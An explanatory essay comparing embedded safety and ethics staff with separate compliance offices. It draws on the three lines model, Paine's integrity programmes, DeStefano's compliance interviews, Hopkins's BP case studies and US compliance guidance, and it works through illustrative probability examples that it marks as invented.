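# Safety and ethics staff in organisations: embedded teams versus separate compliance offices

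## What safety and ethics staff do, and where they can sit

Safety and ethics staff are the people an organisation employs to keep its work from doing harm. Banks have compliance officers and risk managers, aircraft makers have safety engineers, hospitals have ethics committees, and companies that develop artificial intelligence have researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour before release. All of them are paid by organisations that mainly do other work, usually to a deadline.

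An organisation that hires safety and ethics staff has to decide whether to put them inside the teams that build and sell or in a separate office. The usual view is that staff inside a team know more about the work, while staff outside it have more freedom to object. How much each advantage matters depends partly on the staff's duties.

### Four tasks

Safety and ethics staff give advice. For example, a lawyer may tell a product manager what a privacy law permits. They also build safeguards, such as a content filter, a pressure valve, or a test that runs each time someone changes the code. They check what other people have made through inspections, audits and trials, and they sometimes stop a piece of work or try to stop it.

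One person may advise, build safeguards, check work and stop it in the same week, but these tasks have different requirements. An adviser needs colleagues who volunteer their doubts about a plan while it can still change. Building a safeguard takes engineering skill and access to the system. Checking requires independence, since people tend to judge their own work kindly. For this reason, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, tells auditors not to vouch for any activity that they run now or ran recently. Stopping work requires power, which does not always come with a job title.

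### Reporting lines and stop authority

A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. It matters because staff who check a project may have to bring bad news to the person who decides their bonus. Rank matters too. The National Law Review, a legal news site, gives the example of an ethics programme head who is only a director and has to investigate the vice president of sales, who in an American company would normally outrank a director.

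Some organisations give a senior risk or compliance officer two reporting lines. Guidance from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says that a chief risk officer should be accountable to the firm's governing body and should also report to a very senior executive for day-to-day management. The consultancy Ethisphere finds that most compliance departments still sit under the legal department, but many of their heads also have a direct line to the chair of the board committee that oversees them. A direct line lets the officer pass on information that an executive is reluctant to share. Whether it also protects the officer depends on who sets their pay and who can dismiss them, which an organisation chart may not show.

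Stop authority is the formal power to halt or delay a project, a launch or a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). An organisation can give this power to many people. Offshore operators, for example, must include "stop work authority" in their safety programmes, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The wording, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, gives all personnel the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when they see an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. According to FindLaw's page under the same title, work may resume only when the one individual with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger is absent or over, and that decision must be documented in writing.

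The rule covers only imminent danger. It would do little about a hazard that builds up over months, such as a credit-scoring program that treats some applicants unfairly, because nobody can point to the moment when the work became dangerous.

### Embedded units, separate offices and hubs

An embedded unit consists of safety or ethics staff who work inside a product, engineering or research team and report to its managers. A separate office has its own head, who does not report to the managers whose work the office checks. An inspector who spends every day on the factory floor still belongs to a separate office if her boss answers to the board and not to the plant manager, because the distinction depends on reporting lines rather than location.

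The hub-and-spoke model combines embedded staff with a central office. The office sets standards, and designated staff in each team apply them. A business ethics manual from the US International Trade Administration calls staff who link the levels of a company to a central ethics office "business conduct representatives". The manual also allows that a company's size, complexity and resources may justify combining functions. A firm of thirty people is unlikely to need a central office. The model leaves open who sets the representatives' pay. If their team's managers do, the representatives are embedded staff with a contact at headquarters, but if the central office does, they are closer to members of a separate office who sit with the teams.

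### The three lines model

Banks and their regulators often use the three lines model to describe how risk work is divided. The first line is the managers who make and sell the product, and they own the risks that come with it. The second line is specialists in compliance, security or quality, who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which checks the first two and answers to the board.

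The origin of the three lines of defense model seems to be unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and says it became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed the model, and a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% said so. Both surveys asked auditors, who have some stake in the model because it reserves one of the three lines for them.

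The model does not specify where these staff should sit. In its 2020 version, the IIA treated the lines as roles rather than departments. Organisations may combine or separate the first and second lines, and one person may hold both roles. The IIA added that second-line staff are "never fully independent" of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. Schuett also classifies a company's lawyers by role. A legal and compliance team belongs to the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and to the second if it only writes opinions and has no power to decide.

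A new statement, which the IIA's *Statements of Position* dates to 8 July 2026, replaced the earlier paper. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure remains and that second-line staff keep enough organisational separation to identify patterns or emerging risks. This favours a separate office but does not require one. The new definition of the second line covers "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, the risk-management writer Norman Marks objects that production supervisors and much of the finance department would also meet this definition. He doubts that the model would change any decision a board makes. His objection has some force here because challenge is the strongest power in the definition, and staff can challenge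 a launch without having the authority to stop it.

There is little evidence that the model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question, partly, he says, because researchers cannot run randomised trials on company structures and partly because companies apply the model in many ways. The critics he reviews say second-line staff are often too close to profit-seeking staff, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

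Some firms have tried to bring checkers closer to the work by splitting a line into units with labels such as "1B" or "1.5". *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, warns that split lines can dilute or fragment responsibility. A later review, FMSB (2026), is based on discussions with experienced practitioners rather than measured effects. It favours leaving ownership of a risk with the decision-makers closest to it, while experts in the second line challenge their decisions. It adds that problems may persist or recur where firms spread responsibility across teams and make nobody accountable from end to end.

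AI companies were late to adopt this vocabulary. In 2022 Schuett found no public evidence that the large technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted the model, and he wrote that their technical safety and ethics teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar division of labour. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, providers under the code allocate responsibility for systemic risks at five levels, starting with a supervisory board or another independent body.

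### Rules or values

The management scholar Lynn Sharp Paine distinguished compliance-based programmes, which rely on rules, monitoring and punishment to prevent violations, from integrity-based programmes, which rely on shared values and on managers' own responsibility. Organisations commonly run either kind through embedded teams or through a separate office.

| | Compliance-based | Integrity-based |
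|---|---|---|
| **Embedded** | A safety supervisor on a building crew, who reports to the site manager, checks harnesses against a list and writes up anyone without one. | A designer in an app team, who reports to the product manager, asks at planning meetings whether a new feature treats users as the company says it wants to treat them. |
| **Separate** | A bank's compliance department searches traders' messages for breaches and refers offenders for discipline. | A hospital's ethics service, which belongs to no ward, helps doctors reason through hard cases and punishes nobody. |

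The distinction between what staff do and where they sit affects what an organisation can conclude from evidence. For example, if a survey finds that employees behave better under a values-based programme, an organisation can use that finding to decide whether to embed its ethics staff only if the survey also recorded where those staff sat.

### A worked example

An engineer has a week left before a launch. To save two days she reuses an old login routine and skips the test that would have exposed its weakness, so the product now has a flaw. Safety staff will stop the flaw only if they see it, report it, and find that someone with the power to delay the launch heeds the report. The chance of all this happening is a product:

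P(stopped) = P(seen) × P(reported, if seen) × P(heeded, if reported)

The figures in this table are inventions, chosen only to show how the arithmetic works.

| | Seen | Reported | Heeded | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded unit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Separate office | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.216 |

Embedded staff read the code every day and catch most shortcuts, but they leave half of those unreported because a report would make their own manager miss the launch date. The separate office sees far fewer shortcuts but reports nearly all of the ones it sees, and managers heed it a little more often because its head can go to the board. Out of a thousand shortcuts, the embedded staff stop 200 and the separate office stops 216.

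That lead is fragile. If the office's chance of seeing a flaw falls from 0.40 to 0.35, its result drops to 0.189 and the embedded unit comes out ahead. In the original figures, the embedded unit is twice as likely to see a flaw, but once a flaw has been seen, the office is 2.16 times as likely to get it reported and heeded (0.54 against 0.25). The ranking depends on which ratio is larger, and someone has to measure both because an organisation chart doesn't show them.

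The authority to stop a launch also changes the result. If both groups had it, so that every report led to a stop, the embedded unit would stop 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the flaws and the separate office 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which reverses their order. A hub-and-spoke arrangement could do better than either, at 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432, if staff in the spokes saw as much as embedded staff and staff in the hub reported as freely as those in a separate office. It could also combine the weaknesses of both and stop only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10.

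This simplified example leaves out the harm done by halting sound launches, and it treats the three chances as fixed. But staff who expect managers to ignore them will probably report less, and engineers who expect trouble will probably show staff less.

It also takes the number of flaws as given, but an arrangement may change how many flaws other people create. Out of a thousand flaws, 800 get past the embedded unit and 784 get past the separate office. If engineers created just over 2% more flaws because they had a separate office to rely on, the office's advantage would be gone. The consultancy blog banking.vision describes a similar case. The second line had taken over operational controls, and the first line had come to rely on its approvals and no longer saw itself as fully responsible for the quality of its own data. The remedy was to return data collection and the first round of controls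 to the specialist departments, while compliance staff kept responsibility for standards and spot checks. One anecdote cannot show how common this is. The tendency to take less care once an organisation has appointed someone else to take care is called the licensing effect.

Embedding advisers in teams can also reduce the number of flaws reported, because an adviser who sits near an engineer might talk her out of a shortcut that would have caused one.

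## The case for placing them inside the teams that build

The case for embedding starts with the idea that the people who make a decision should answer for its ethics. It adds that specialists can help them most while the decision is still open. Lynn Sharp Paine, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued influentially for the first idea in *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), which contrasts compliance-based with integrity-based programmes. She did not argue for where specialists should sit, so that part of the case needs other support.

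### Paine's two strategies

Paine distinguishes compliance-based programmes from integrity-based ones. Lawyers usually lead a compliance-based programme, which assumes that employees weigh their own gain against the chance of getting caught. An integrity-based programme aims at self-governance: a company chooses guiding principles, and its people apply them without waiting for an order. Managers lead it, mainly through education, their own example and accountability. It assumes that people care about values and what their colleagues do, as well as money. It also keeps a concern for the law, so a company that adopts it still has rules.

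Paine argues that legal compliance is too low a standard. Regan (2006), in *Risky Business*, an essay on ethics in law firms, quotes her warning that managers who define ethics as compliance endorse "a code of moral mediocrity". By his account, she thinks an integrity strategy requires top managers to show that they will decide by the company's stated values, and requires those values to be part of strategic plans, budgets, performance measurement, and decisions about promotion and pay. Lawyers control almost none of those things, which is a practical reason for making ethics a job for managers.

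Scandals of the period help explain the appeal of this view. Aguilar (1994), another Harvard business professor, cites Beech-Nut, which sold fake apple juice, and Sears, which padded car repair bills. The law already forbade cheating customers, so a company rule against it would have added little. A repair chain can print such a rule in its handbook and still set sales targets that an honest mechanic cannot meet, and only managers can change those targets.

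In an interview with the magazine strategy+business, Paine gave managers four tests for any action: whether it serves a worthwhile purpose, fits the relevant principles, respects the legitimate claims of the people it affects, and is within the company's authority, resources and competence. A manager can apply all four in an ordinary planning meeting, and the last concerns engineering as much as morals.

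Regan cites research by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick as some support for her assumptions about people. Monitoring and penalties tended to make people treat a choice as a business matter and calculate whether cheating would pay. Without penalties, people were more likely to see the choice as an ethical one and to cooperate because they thought it right. Strong penalties also produced cooperation, since cheating no longer paid. Weak penalties produced the least cooperation, because people still calculated and found that cheating paid. This is a problem for integrity-based programmes, because a company that eases its monitoring without removing it may end up with weak enforcement, which Regan calls the worst of all possible worlds.

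None of this settles where specialists should sit. One of Paine's steps is to set up reporting relationships that bring in other perspectives to keep decisions objective, which sounds more like an argument for some distance. Her Harvard publications page summarises an article on Nike, whose board created a corporate responsibility committee in 2001. Paine concluded that many if not most companies could use such a committee, in part to offer constructive criticism and drive accountability. Popular advice also mixed the two ideas. In 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *Honor System* told companies to hire an ethics officer and to win over line managers, because employees copy them.

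Paine's view supports embedding only if managers handle ethics better when the specialist works for them. They may not, because a product manager can leave ethics to an adviser at the next desk as easily as to a separate compliance office.

### Hearing about problems early

Safety and ethics staff embedded in a team hear about its plans before anyone writes them down. They are there when someone suggests reusing old code or dropping a test, and they know which deadline is making people nervous. A separate office usually learns of a plan when the team submits a form, and the team decides what to include.

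The fullest evidence on how separation affects this flow of information comes from corporate lawyers. DeStefano (2014), in *Creating a Culture of Compliance*, questioned the demand by some US agencies that companies guilty of misconduct appoint a chief compliance officer who does not report to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer. She interviewed 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large American companies. *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), a shorter version of the work in The Practice, reports that many of the compliance officers complained of isolation, with colleagues afraid to talk to them or invite them to meetings. Many said they needed an insider's view and employees' trust to spot a problem before it grew.

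These interviews support embedding less than they first appear to. DeStefano did not choose her interviewees at random, and she presents her conclusions as hypotheses. More importantly, she compares a compliance department outside the legal department with one inside it, and the legal department is also a separate office, since the general counsel does not report to the managers of sales or engineering. Her interviewees said their colleagues kept quiet because compliance officers have no duty to keep a confidence. Colleagues would probably be just as quiet around an embedded adviser who was equally free to pass things on. An adviser who promised confidentiality would hear more but would be less able to act on it.

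A company can try to get both kinds of information. Workforce's *The Ethical Company* describes how Raytheon, the American defence contractor, had full-time ethics officers in all its major business units and a central ethics office that took letters and emails from employees. An engineer with a doubt could talk to the officer in her unit, or write to the central office if she distrusted the unit.

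Regan uses the case of John Gellene, a bankruptcy lawyer at Milbank Tweed, to show why the timing matters. Gellene was preparing the bankruptcy of Bucyrus-Erie, a manufacturer, when a partner asked whether his group or the corporate group should take on a separate matter for South Street, the manufacturer's main secured creditor. Gellene took it for his own group. When he later applied to the court to represent Bucyrus-Erie, the rules required him to disclose the connection, and he did not. Regan blames him for failing to disclose it and also for taking the work, which made honest disclosure much harder for him. If he had passed the work to the corporate group, the firm would still have had a connection to disclose, but he would have had less reason to hide it.

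An adviser in Gellene's group might have heard about that call the same day, while someone checking the court papers months later would have seen only a form with nothing obviously wrong on it. Regan mentions that firms can instead send every possible conflict of interest to a committee, so that nobody has to rely on one lawyer's ability to resist temptation. Such a committee can be entirely separate and still act early, provided that a rule sends it each new matter and lawyers obey the rule. Embedded staff have the greatest advantage where nobody could have written such a rule, because nobody knew in advance which decision would matter.

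### Changing a design before it sets

Knowledge is more useful when it comes early, while changes are still easy to make. Moving a wall takes an hour on a drawing but may take a month once the roof is on. Software is similar, because other code soon comes to depend on early choices.

A small calculation shows how this affects the need for power. Suppose a manager thinks only of her own team. She will fix a flaw if the fix costs less than the loss she expects from leaving it alone:

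cost of fix < P(failure) × loss to the team

In an invented example, a flaw has a 10% chance of causing a failure that would lose the team 100 working days, so the expected loss is 10 days. The manager agrees to fix the flaw as soon as someone points it out at the design stage, when the fix takes 2 days, but she refuses just before launch, when it takes 30.

Suppose that customers would also lose the equivalent of 400 days in a failure. The expected loss to everyone is 0.1 × 500 = 50 days, so even the late fix is worth making. But the manager will make it only if someone persuades her to count the customers' losses or forces her to act. A late checker therefore needs stop authority or an appeal to someone senior, whereas the early adviser needed only to be right. This strengthens the case for embedding, because organisations grant advisory roles more readily than stop authority.

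Advising early is also harder because nobody knows at the design stage which of a hundred possible flaws is real. If a failure would set the team back 100 days and each flaw has a 1% chance of causing it, the expected loss from each flaw is one day. A manager who thinks only of her team will not spend two days on it. People will soon stop listening to an adviser who raises all hundred. Some flaws also appear only when the product runs. Embedding can therefore reduce the number of late objections, but it cannot replace a late check.

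### Skill and standing

Engineers are more likely to accept an objection from someone who understands the system. A safety specialist who has worked on the code can identify which line will fail and propose a repair, while an outside reviewer with a checklist can usually report only that a document is missing. Critics of the three lines model have long complained that second-line staff lack the skill to challenge the people they oversee, and working in a team every day is one way to acquire that skill.

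A separate office can hire engineers too, but they would find it harder to keep up their knowledge of a particular system, which goes out of date within months if the system changes every week. The argument for embedding staff is therefore stronger for fast-moving technical work than for tasks like checking whether salespeople have recorded their gifts.

DeStefano also notes that companies often create a chief compliance officer by promoting the general counsel's deputy, but the new title does not come with the legal department's standing. One such officer told her that chief executives would still want to hear from the general counsel, whom they already trusted. General counsels had taken years to win a place among senior executives. By the same reasoning, a safety engineer who has spent ten years in a team may have more influence there than a newly appointed head of safety who sits on the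 executive committee.

But people can believe an expert for the wrong reasons. DeStefano cites research by Robert Eli Rosen and colleagues, which found that companies where lawyers ran compliance perceived more legal risk and felt more closely watched, yet the lawyers were worse than other professionals at building effective programmes. The lawyers also followed their company's lead, organising compliance to match its commitment where it had one and sometimes helping it to resist regulation where it did not. Embedded specialists face a similar pull, since an engineer with the skill to find a flaw can also argue convincingly that it is acceptable. Regan makes the related point that lawyers' training helps them to persuade themselves that they have broken no rule.

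### Leaving responsibility with those who act

An old principle in safety management is that safety is a line responsibility, meaning that the manager who runs the work answers for accidents in it and the safety specialist advises. The principle fits embedding well, since an embedded adviser shares a boss and a deadline with the person who must act on the advice. It also agrees with the view in banking that the decision-makers closest to a risk should keep ownership of it. Neither idea requires embedding, however, because a line manager can answer for safety while taking advice from a central office.

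The argument for embedding safety and ethics staff is that separating them changes how people describe a decision. DeStefano draws on work by Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel on ethical blind spots, which are moral questions that people don't recognise as moral. Boundaries between departments encourage these blind spots, because each department can describe a choice in terms of its own field. Her example is Ford, where the people in charge treated it as a business decision to keep selling the Pinto car despite evidence that it would cause fatal accidents. If ethics has its own department, everyone else may find it easier to treat an ethical question as one of finance or engineering.

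DeStefano expects something similar to happen to lawyers. Several compliance officers told her that lawyers say what a company can do, while compliance staff say what it should do. The general counsels disagreed and thought both questions were still theirs. DeStefano worries that once another department is in charge of what the company should do, colleagues will expect lawyers to say only what it can do. Engineers with a separate safety office might likewise stop asking whether a feature is safe and ask only whether it will pass review.

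A narrow legal answer can miss the purpose of a rule. Regan recounts a case at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 1997, Enron was setting up a partnership called Chewco and considered letting its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, invest in it. The company's lawyers advised that it would have to disclose this because Fastow counted as an "executive officer". Enron replaced him with one of his subordinates, Michael Kopper, who it believed did not count as one. The rule was meant to warn investors when top managers had a conflict of interest, and Kopper depended on Fastow's goodwill. A lawyer who asked what the rule was for could have told Enron to disclose Kopper's involvement.

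This is a good argument for integrity-based programmes but a weaker one for embedding. An ethics adviser who reported to Fastow would have had a strong reason to accept the substitution. Gellene's case also shows the risk of relying on judgement alone, because the disclosure rule he broke existed to take the decision away from lawyers who might talk themselves out of disclosing.

Local managers strongly influence how their staff behave. One of DeStefano's interviewees worried less about the example set by top executives than about managers in the middle of the company. The interviewee said that warehouse workers judge the ethics programme by their own supervisor, and if he excuses a favourite for coming in late, they don't believe any of it. This is a reason to put effort into supervisors, but also to be cautious about putting them in charge of ethics staff, because some supervisors are the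 problem.

Pay can undo the benefits of embedding. Regan cites the legal scholar Donald Langevoort, who thinks integrity programmes will struggle in highly competitive industries, especially where firms reward the top sellers heavily and treat the slowest harshly. Ethical behaviour then puts employees at a disadvantage, and they conclude that the company's values are unrealistic or insincere. An embedded adviser in such a firm depends on a manager who is competing for those rewards, so embedding leaves responsibility with people who will act responsibly only if it does not cost them their bonus.

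### When the law requires ethics

Much of this case draws on a distinction between compliance and ethics that is open to a philosophical objection. Paine's followers hold that compliance is necessary for ethics but not sufficient, so ethics begins where the requirements end. After Enron's failure, American legislators and regulators began to require ethics as well. But if a company adopts an ethics programme because the law demands one, the programme looks like a form of compliance. Each time a regulator makes a good practice mandatory, the practice moves from ethics to compliance. On this definition, a company could improve its conduct for decades and only become more compliant. Talk of "raising the bar" makes the problem worse, because it suggests that being ethical means obeying more restrictions.

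The worry also has practical grounds. Regan explains that under US sentencing guidelines, a company whose employees break the law may receive a lighter penalty if it had an effective compliance programme. Courts and agencies find it hard to tell an effective programme from a cosmetic one, so a company can benefit from paying for only the visible parts: a code, a course and an officer. A statement of values is easy to add, and most large firms now have one, so we can learn little about a firm from the fact that it has one.

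The best reply is that the distinction concerns people's reasons and judgement, and a legal duty does not fix either. Suppose the law requires a safety test. One engineer runs it because she fears a fine, and another would have run it anyway. They will probably behave differently when they meet a hazard that no rule covers. Even a law that obliges a company to train its staff and discuss hard cases cannot settle in advance what they will notice or decide. On this account, a company makes ethical progress when its people handle unregulated cases better, and a growing rule book is not evidence for or against that. The reply gives up the idea that ethics is a separate set of actions beyond the law, but an integrity-based programme does not need that idea.

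A company's own words can also commit it to more than the law does. Scully and Meyerson (1993), in *The Separation of Law and Justice*, studied two companies, one of which defined ethics more narrowly than the other. That company's narrow definition made people sceptical of its commitment but kept their expectations under control. The broad definition exposed the other company to claims that appealed to its own standards and language. This helps anyone who wants to object from inside. A designer whose company has promised to treat users fairly can quote the promise at a planning meeting, even if the company made it because of a regulator.

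Penalties and values don't have to compete, either. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who studied how governments regulate industry, argue that executives have both a profit-seeking and a law-abiding self, an idea Regan adopts. They advise regulators to assume goodwill at first and keep punishment in the background for those who abuse it. If they are right, a legal requirement can protect an integrity-based programme as long as the threat of punishment does not dominate everyday work. In a later chapter, summarised on her Harvard page, Paine maintains that her distinction is valid but not as widely understood as it should be, and adds that integrity is a matter for boards as well as managers.

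A regulator can easily check whether a compliance officer reports to the board, but not whether a designer's question changed a plan. One general counsel told DeStefano that a number of the early compliance departments grew out of efforts to resolve scandals, and that they started to look like best practice once enough big companies had them. Part of the preference for separate offices may therefore exist because outsiders can see them.

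## The case for a separate office

Independence from managers is a better argument for a separate office than visibility. If a manager decides what a safety specialist earns, the specialist has some reason to soften any news that would make the manager miss a deadline. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who wrote books on two disasters at the oil company BP, has developed this argument at length for industrial safety. American officials have written parts of it into rules for companies.

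### How a warning gets lost

Suppose an engineer at a gas plant thinks a worn valve has a 2% chance of failing this year. If she insists on a repair, the plant will miss its production target and she will lose a bonus of $3,000. If she says nothing, she will probably get away with it. On money alone, speaking up pays only if a failure would cost her more than

$3,000 / 0.02 = $150,000

and few engineers would lose that much over a valve they had doubted in private. These are made-up figures, and most engineers care about more than money. But she doesn't have to lie to protect her bonus. She can call the risk moderate when she thinks it is high, and she may half believe it.

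Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo point out in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* that people also want their boss's approval and want to feel useful. In 2016 and 2017 they watched meetings, interviewed staff and read documents at an unnamed oil and gas company. The safety manager of each operating unit answered to the unit's general manager, who was also responsible for production and schedules. The researchers argue that nobody in this position wants to conclude that a risk is intolerable, so people rate it as moderate and carry on.

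Everyone on a project works to the same deadline, so a kinder manager would not remove the schedule pressure. Hopkins told Kerin (2024), in *'Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much'*, that staff are almost always under pressure to go faster and spend less, often with bonuses for doing so. He thinks this pressure biases their risk assessments towards the quickest or cheapest option.

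People who work together also come to share an idea of what is normal. A technical standard at the company that Monteiro and colleagues studied required a gas separator and a flare, which burns off waste gas, for a certain oil-well job. One regional unit had too few flares. A team from the unit ran a simple hazard analysis and decided that the job could go ahead without a flare if someone monitored the air with portable gas detectors. The unit approved three such exceptions in two months. On the day of the accident, nobody monitored the air. Two hours after the work began, a cloud of gas caught fire and severely injured two operators. The experts who had written the standard worked in a separate engineering division, but the company let the unit's managers approve exceptions themselves, and nobody had consulted the experts.

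With a separate chain of managers, safety staff can take a warning to senior executives without going through the managers of the unit concerned. At the same company, two senior executives asked the corporate safety department to look for bad maintenance practices. Its expert found that units were removing and replacing bolts on pipe joints while the pipes were still under pressure, to save time before a planned shutdown. The company's procedure for this left out important requirements of the industry standard. The expert told the units' leaders at a meeting, but stopping would have delayed maintenance already under way, so the decision went up to the two executives. They suspended the practice at once, despite the cost. An engineer in one of the units could have found the same fault, but she would have had to report it through her own boss.

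These executives had asked for bad news, which helped. Hopkins says that top executives' bonuses depend largely on the share price, and that board members tend to accept reassuring reports uncritically. Some boards avoid asking too much because they fear personal liability. A separate reporting chain therefore removes the conflict of interest from the project but moves some of it higher up. This is an improvement if the people at the top would lose more from a disaster than from a delay, which is more likely when the risk is an explosion than when it is slow harm to customers.

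### What American rules ask for

Section 8B2.1 of the U.S. federal sentencing guidelines defines the kind of compliance programme that can earn a company a lighter penalty. The company must put someone senior in overall charge, and whoever runs the programme day to day must have "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access" to the board or one of its committees (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2013).

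Direct access protects a compliance manager's ability to raise a warning but not her pay, so her bonus could still depend on the head of sales.

U.S. prosecutors assess compliance programmes using the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which dates from 2017 and was updated in September 2024 (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, 2024). One of its three main questions is whether a programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". Under the heading "Autonomy and Resources", prosecutors consider whether compliance staff have enough seniority, people and autonomy from management, such as direct access to the board or its audit committee. They also ask where the company houses compliance, which may be in the legal department, a business function or an independent office. They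 judge each company individually, on factors including its size and industry, so no single structure guarantees a favourable assessment.

According to JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Its Corporate Compliance Programs Guidance*, the Justice Department now expects compliance staff to have resources reasonably similar to those of other key functions. A bank that buys its traders the best data tools but gives compliance only a spreadsheet would have to justify the difference.

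These rules promise lighter penalties, so they have less influence on companies that don't expect to be penalised. Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* (2026) reports that American authorities have brought fewer corporate cases since the Trump administration took office, though they still consider compliance programmes when deciding on charges and penalties. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced what it called its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

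Health care has the strictest advice. In November 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services issued general guidance on compliance programmes. Under this guidance, the compliance officer "should report directly to the CEO or the board" (quoted in Compliance Today, 2024), and should not lead or report to the legal or financial functions or give legal or financial advice. Crowell & Moring's *OIG Issues Updated General Compliance Program Guidance* lists further exclusions, including the delivery of care, coding and billing, where an officer in charge would have to check her own work.

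According to the law firm Hall Render, the inspector general had already largely required this separation in corporate integrity agreements, which health care companies sign when they settle accusations of wrongdoing.

### Compliance and the legal department

The case for separating compliance from the legal department is a little different from the case for separating it from production. A general counsel has no production target, but has a duty to defend the company. Suppose an audit finds that a hospital has overcharged the government. The compliance officer may want to report the error and repay the money at once, while the general counsel may first want to limit what the hospital admits. Both may have good reasons, and the board ought to hear them, but if the compliance officer reports to the general counsel, the board may hear only the general counsel's reasons.

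In *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, Kusserow (2023) makes this conflict of interest the main objection to combining compliance and legal. He reports that legal counsel oversee the compliance officer in 15% of organisations. Ethisphere finds that most compliance departments across industries still report to legal, so Kusserow's figure probably reflects health care, where the inspector general has pressed for separation for years.

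No published study seems to have measured whether companies behaved better after they separated compliance from legal. DeStefano interviewed general counsels and compliance officers about their views of the split but did not measure misconduct. A good study would be difficult because companies often make the change after a scandal, sometimes because a settlement requires it, and a company is likely to look better after its worst year whatever it does. A stronger compliance office might also find violations that the old one had missed, so recorded misconduct could rise while actual misconduct fell. For now, the inspector general's advice is based on a plausible argument and on officials' experience with companies where misconduct occurred.

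### Hopkins on structure and culture

In *Organising for Safety*, Hopkins argues that an organisation's structure largely determines its culture, a thesis quoted from the book's first page in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019). Many companies try to improve safety by winning their employees' hearts and minds, but Hopkins thinks they should start with structure. According to the bookseller Boffins Bookshop, the book includes case studies from the petroleum industry, mining and the Australian Air Force.

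Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”*, defines culture as a group's collective practices, or "the way we do things around here". He prefers this definition because managers can change practices directly, while adults' values rarely change as planned. Values tend to follow practices. Few people wore seat belts until the law required it, and now most think belts are a good idea. Paine's integrity-based programme starts with principles and then aligns budgets and promotions with them, whereas Hopkins would change the reporting lines and rewards first and expect the principles to follow.

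He gives the example of railways near Sydney. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, drivers faced sanctions for running late, and many employees' only job was to keep trains on time. Punctuality became the culture, and drivers sometimes sped to stay on schedule. An inquiry found that this contributed to a fatal accident in 1999. The example shows that an organisation can produce a habit by assigning people to it and measuring it, but not that those people need their own chain of command.

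His main evidence on that point comes from BP, where an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, BP ran its sites as separate businesses and centrally controlled finance but not process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous substances). An independent panel found that BP had given refinery managers a great deal of discretion without clearly defining who was responsible for process safety.

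In 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. Hopkins found that BP's engineers there answered to line managers. When an engineer proposed a safer method, his manager could weigh it against cost and production and reject it before any senior engineer had considered it.

BP then created a Safety and Operational Risk function. Each business unit had a manager from this function on its management committee, but he reported to a more senior safety manager, whose own boss sat on the group's executive committee and reported to the chief executive. The function's specialists also had defined rights to intervene in operations. Hopkins says the safety manager could now stand up to the head of the unit without endangering his career. One of these managers told Hopkins, unprompted, that structure builds culture. Hopkins also recommends that senior people in the safety line evaluate the specialists'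 performance, and that the specialists receive no bonus for production, profit or cost reduction.

Hopkins told Kerin that BP's design significantly improved process safety, but he gave no figures. The manager's remark is also weak evidence, since someone with a job in the new structure has reason to think well of it. Hopkins's definition of culture also makes part of his thesis true almost automatically. If culture is what people do, and BP hires people to check wells, then checking wells becomes part of BP's culture. The more interesting claim is that managers outside the safety function also began to decide differently, and supporting it requires evidence from their decisions.

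### How far accident cases can support a rule

Investigators study companies that had accidents, which makes their findings hard to generalise. In a hypothetical group of 100 oil companies, 70 leave safety to local managers and 30 have a separate safety line. Ten have a major accident, and seven of them left safety to local managers. The accident reports would make local control look dangerous, but the accident rate is 10% in both groups (7 of 70 and 3 of 30). Correcting that impression requires data on the 90 companies without accidents, and few people write about those.

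Hopkins says BP was among the most decentralised of the major oil and gas companies when its well blew out. This comparison has some value as evidence because BP's rivals faced similar hazards. But BP is only one company, and its two disasters are not independent evidence, since the same habits and budget pressures may have contributed to both.

Other inquiries support the same conclusion. Monteiro and colleagues cite the investigation of the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. The plant's owner, TEPCO, never listed a severe accident among its risks at central risk meetings because it expected the plant department to deal with nuclear safety. They also cite the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and recommended separating technical authority from responsibility for schedules and costs. These cases strengthen the argument, but all of them come from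 investigations that began with a failure.

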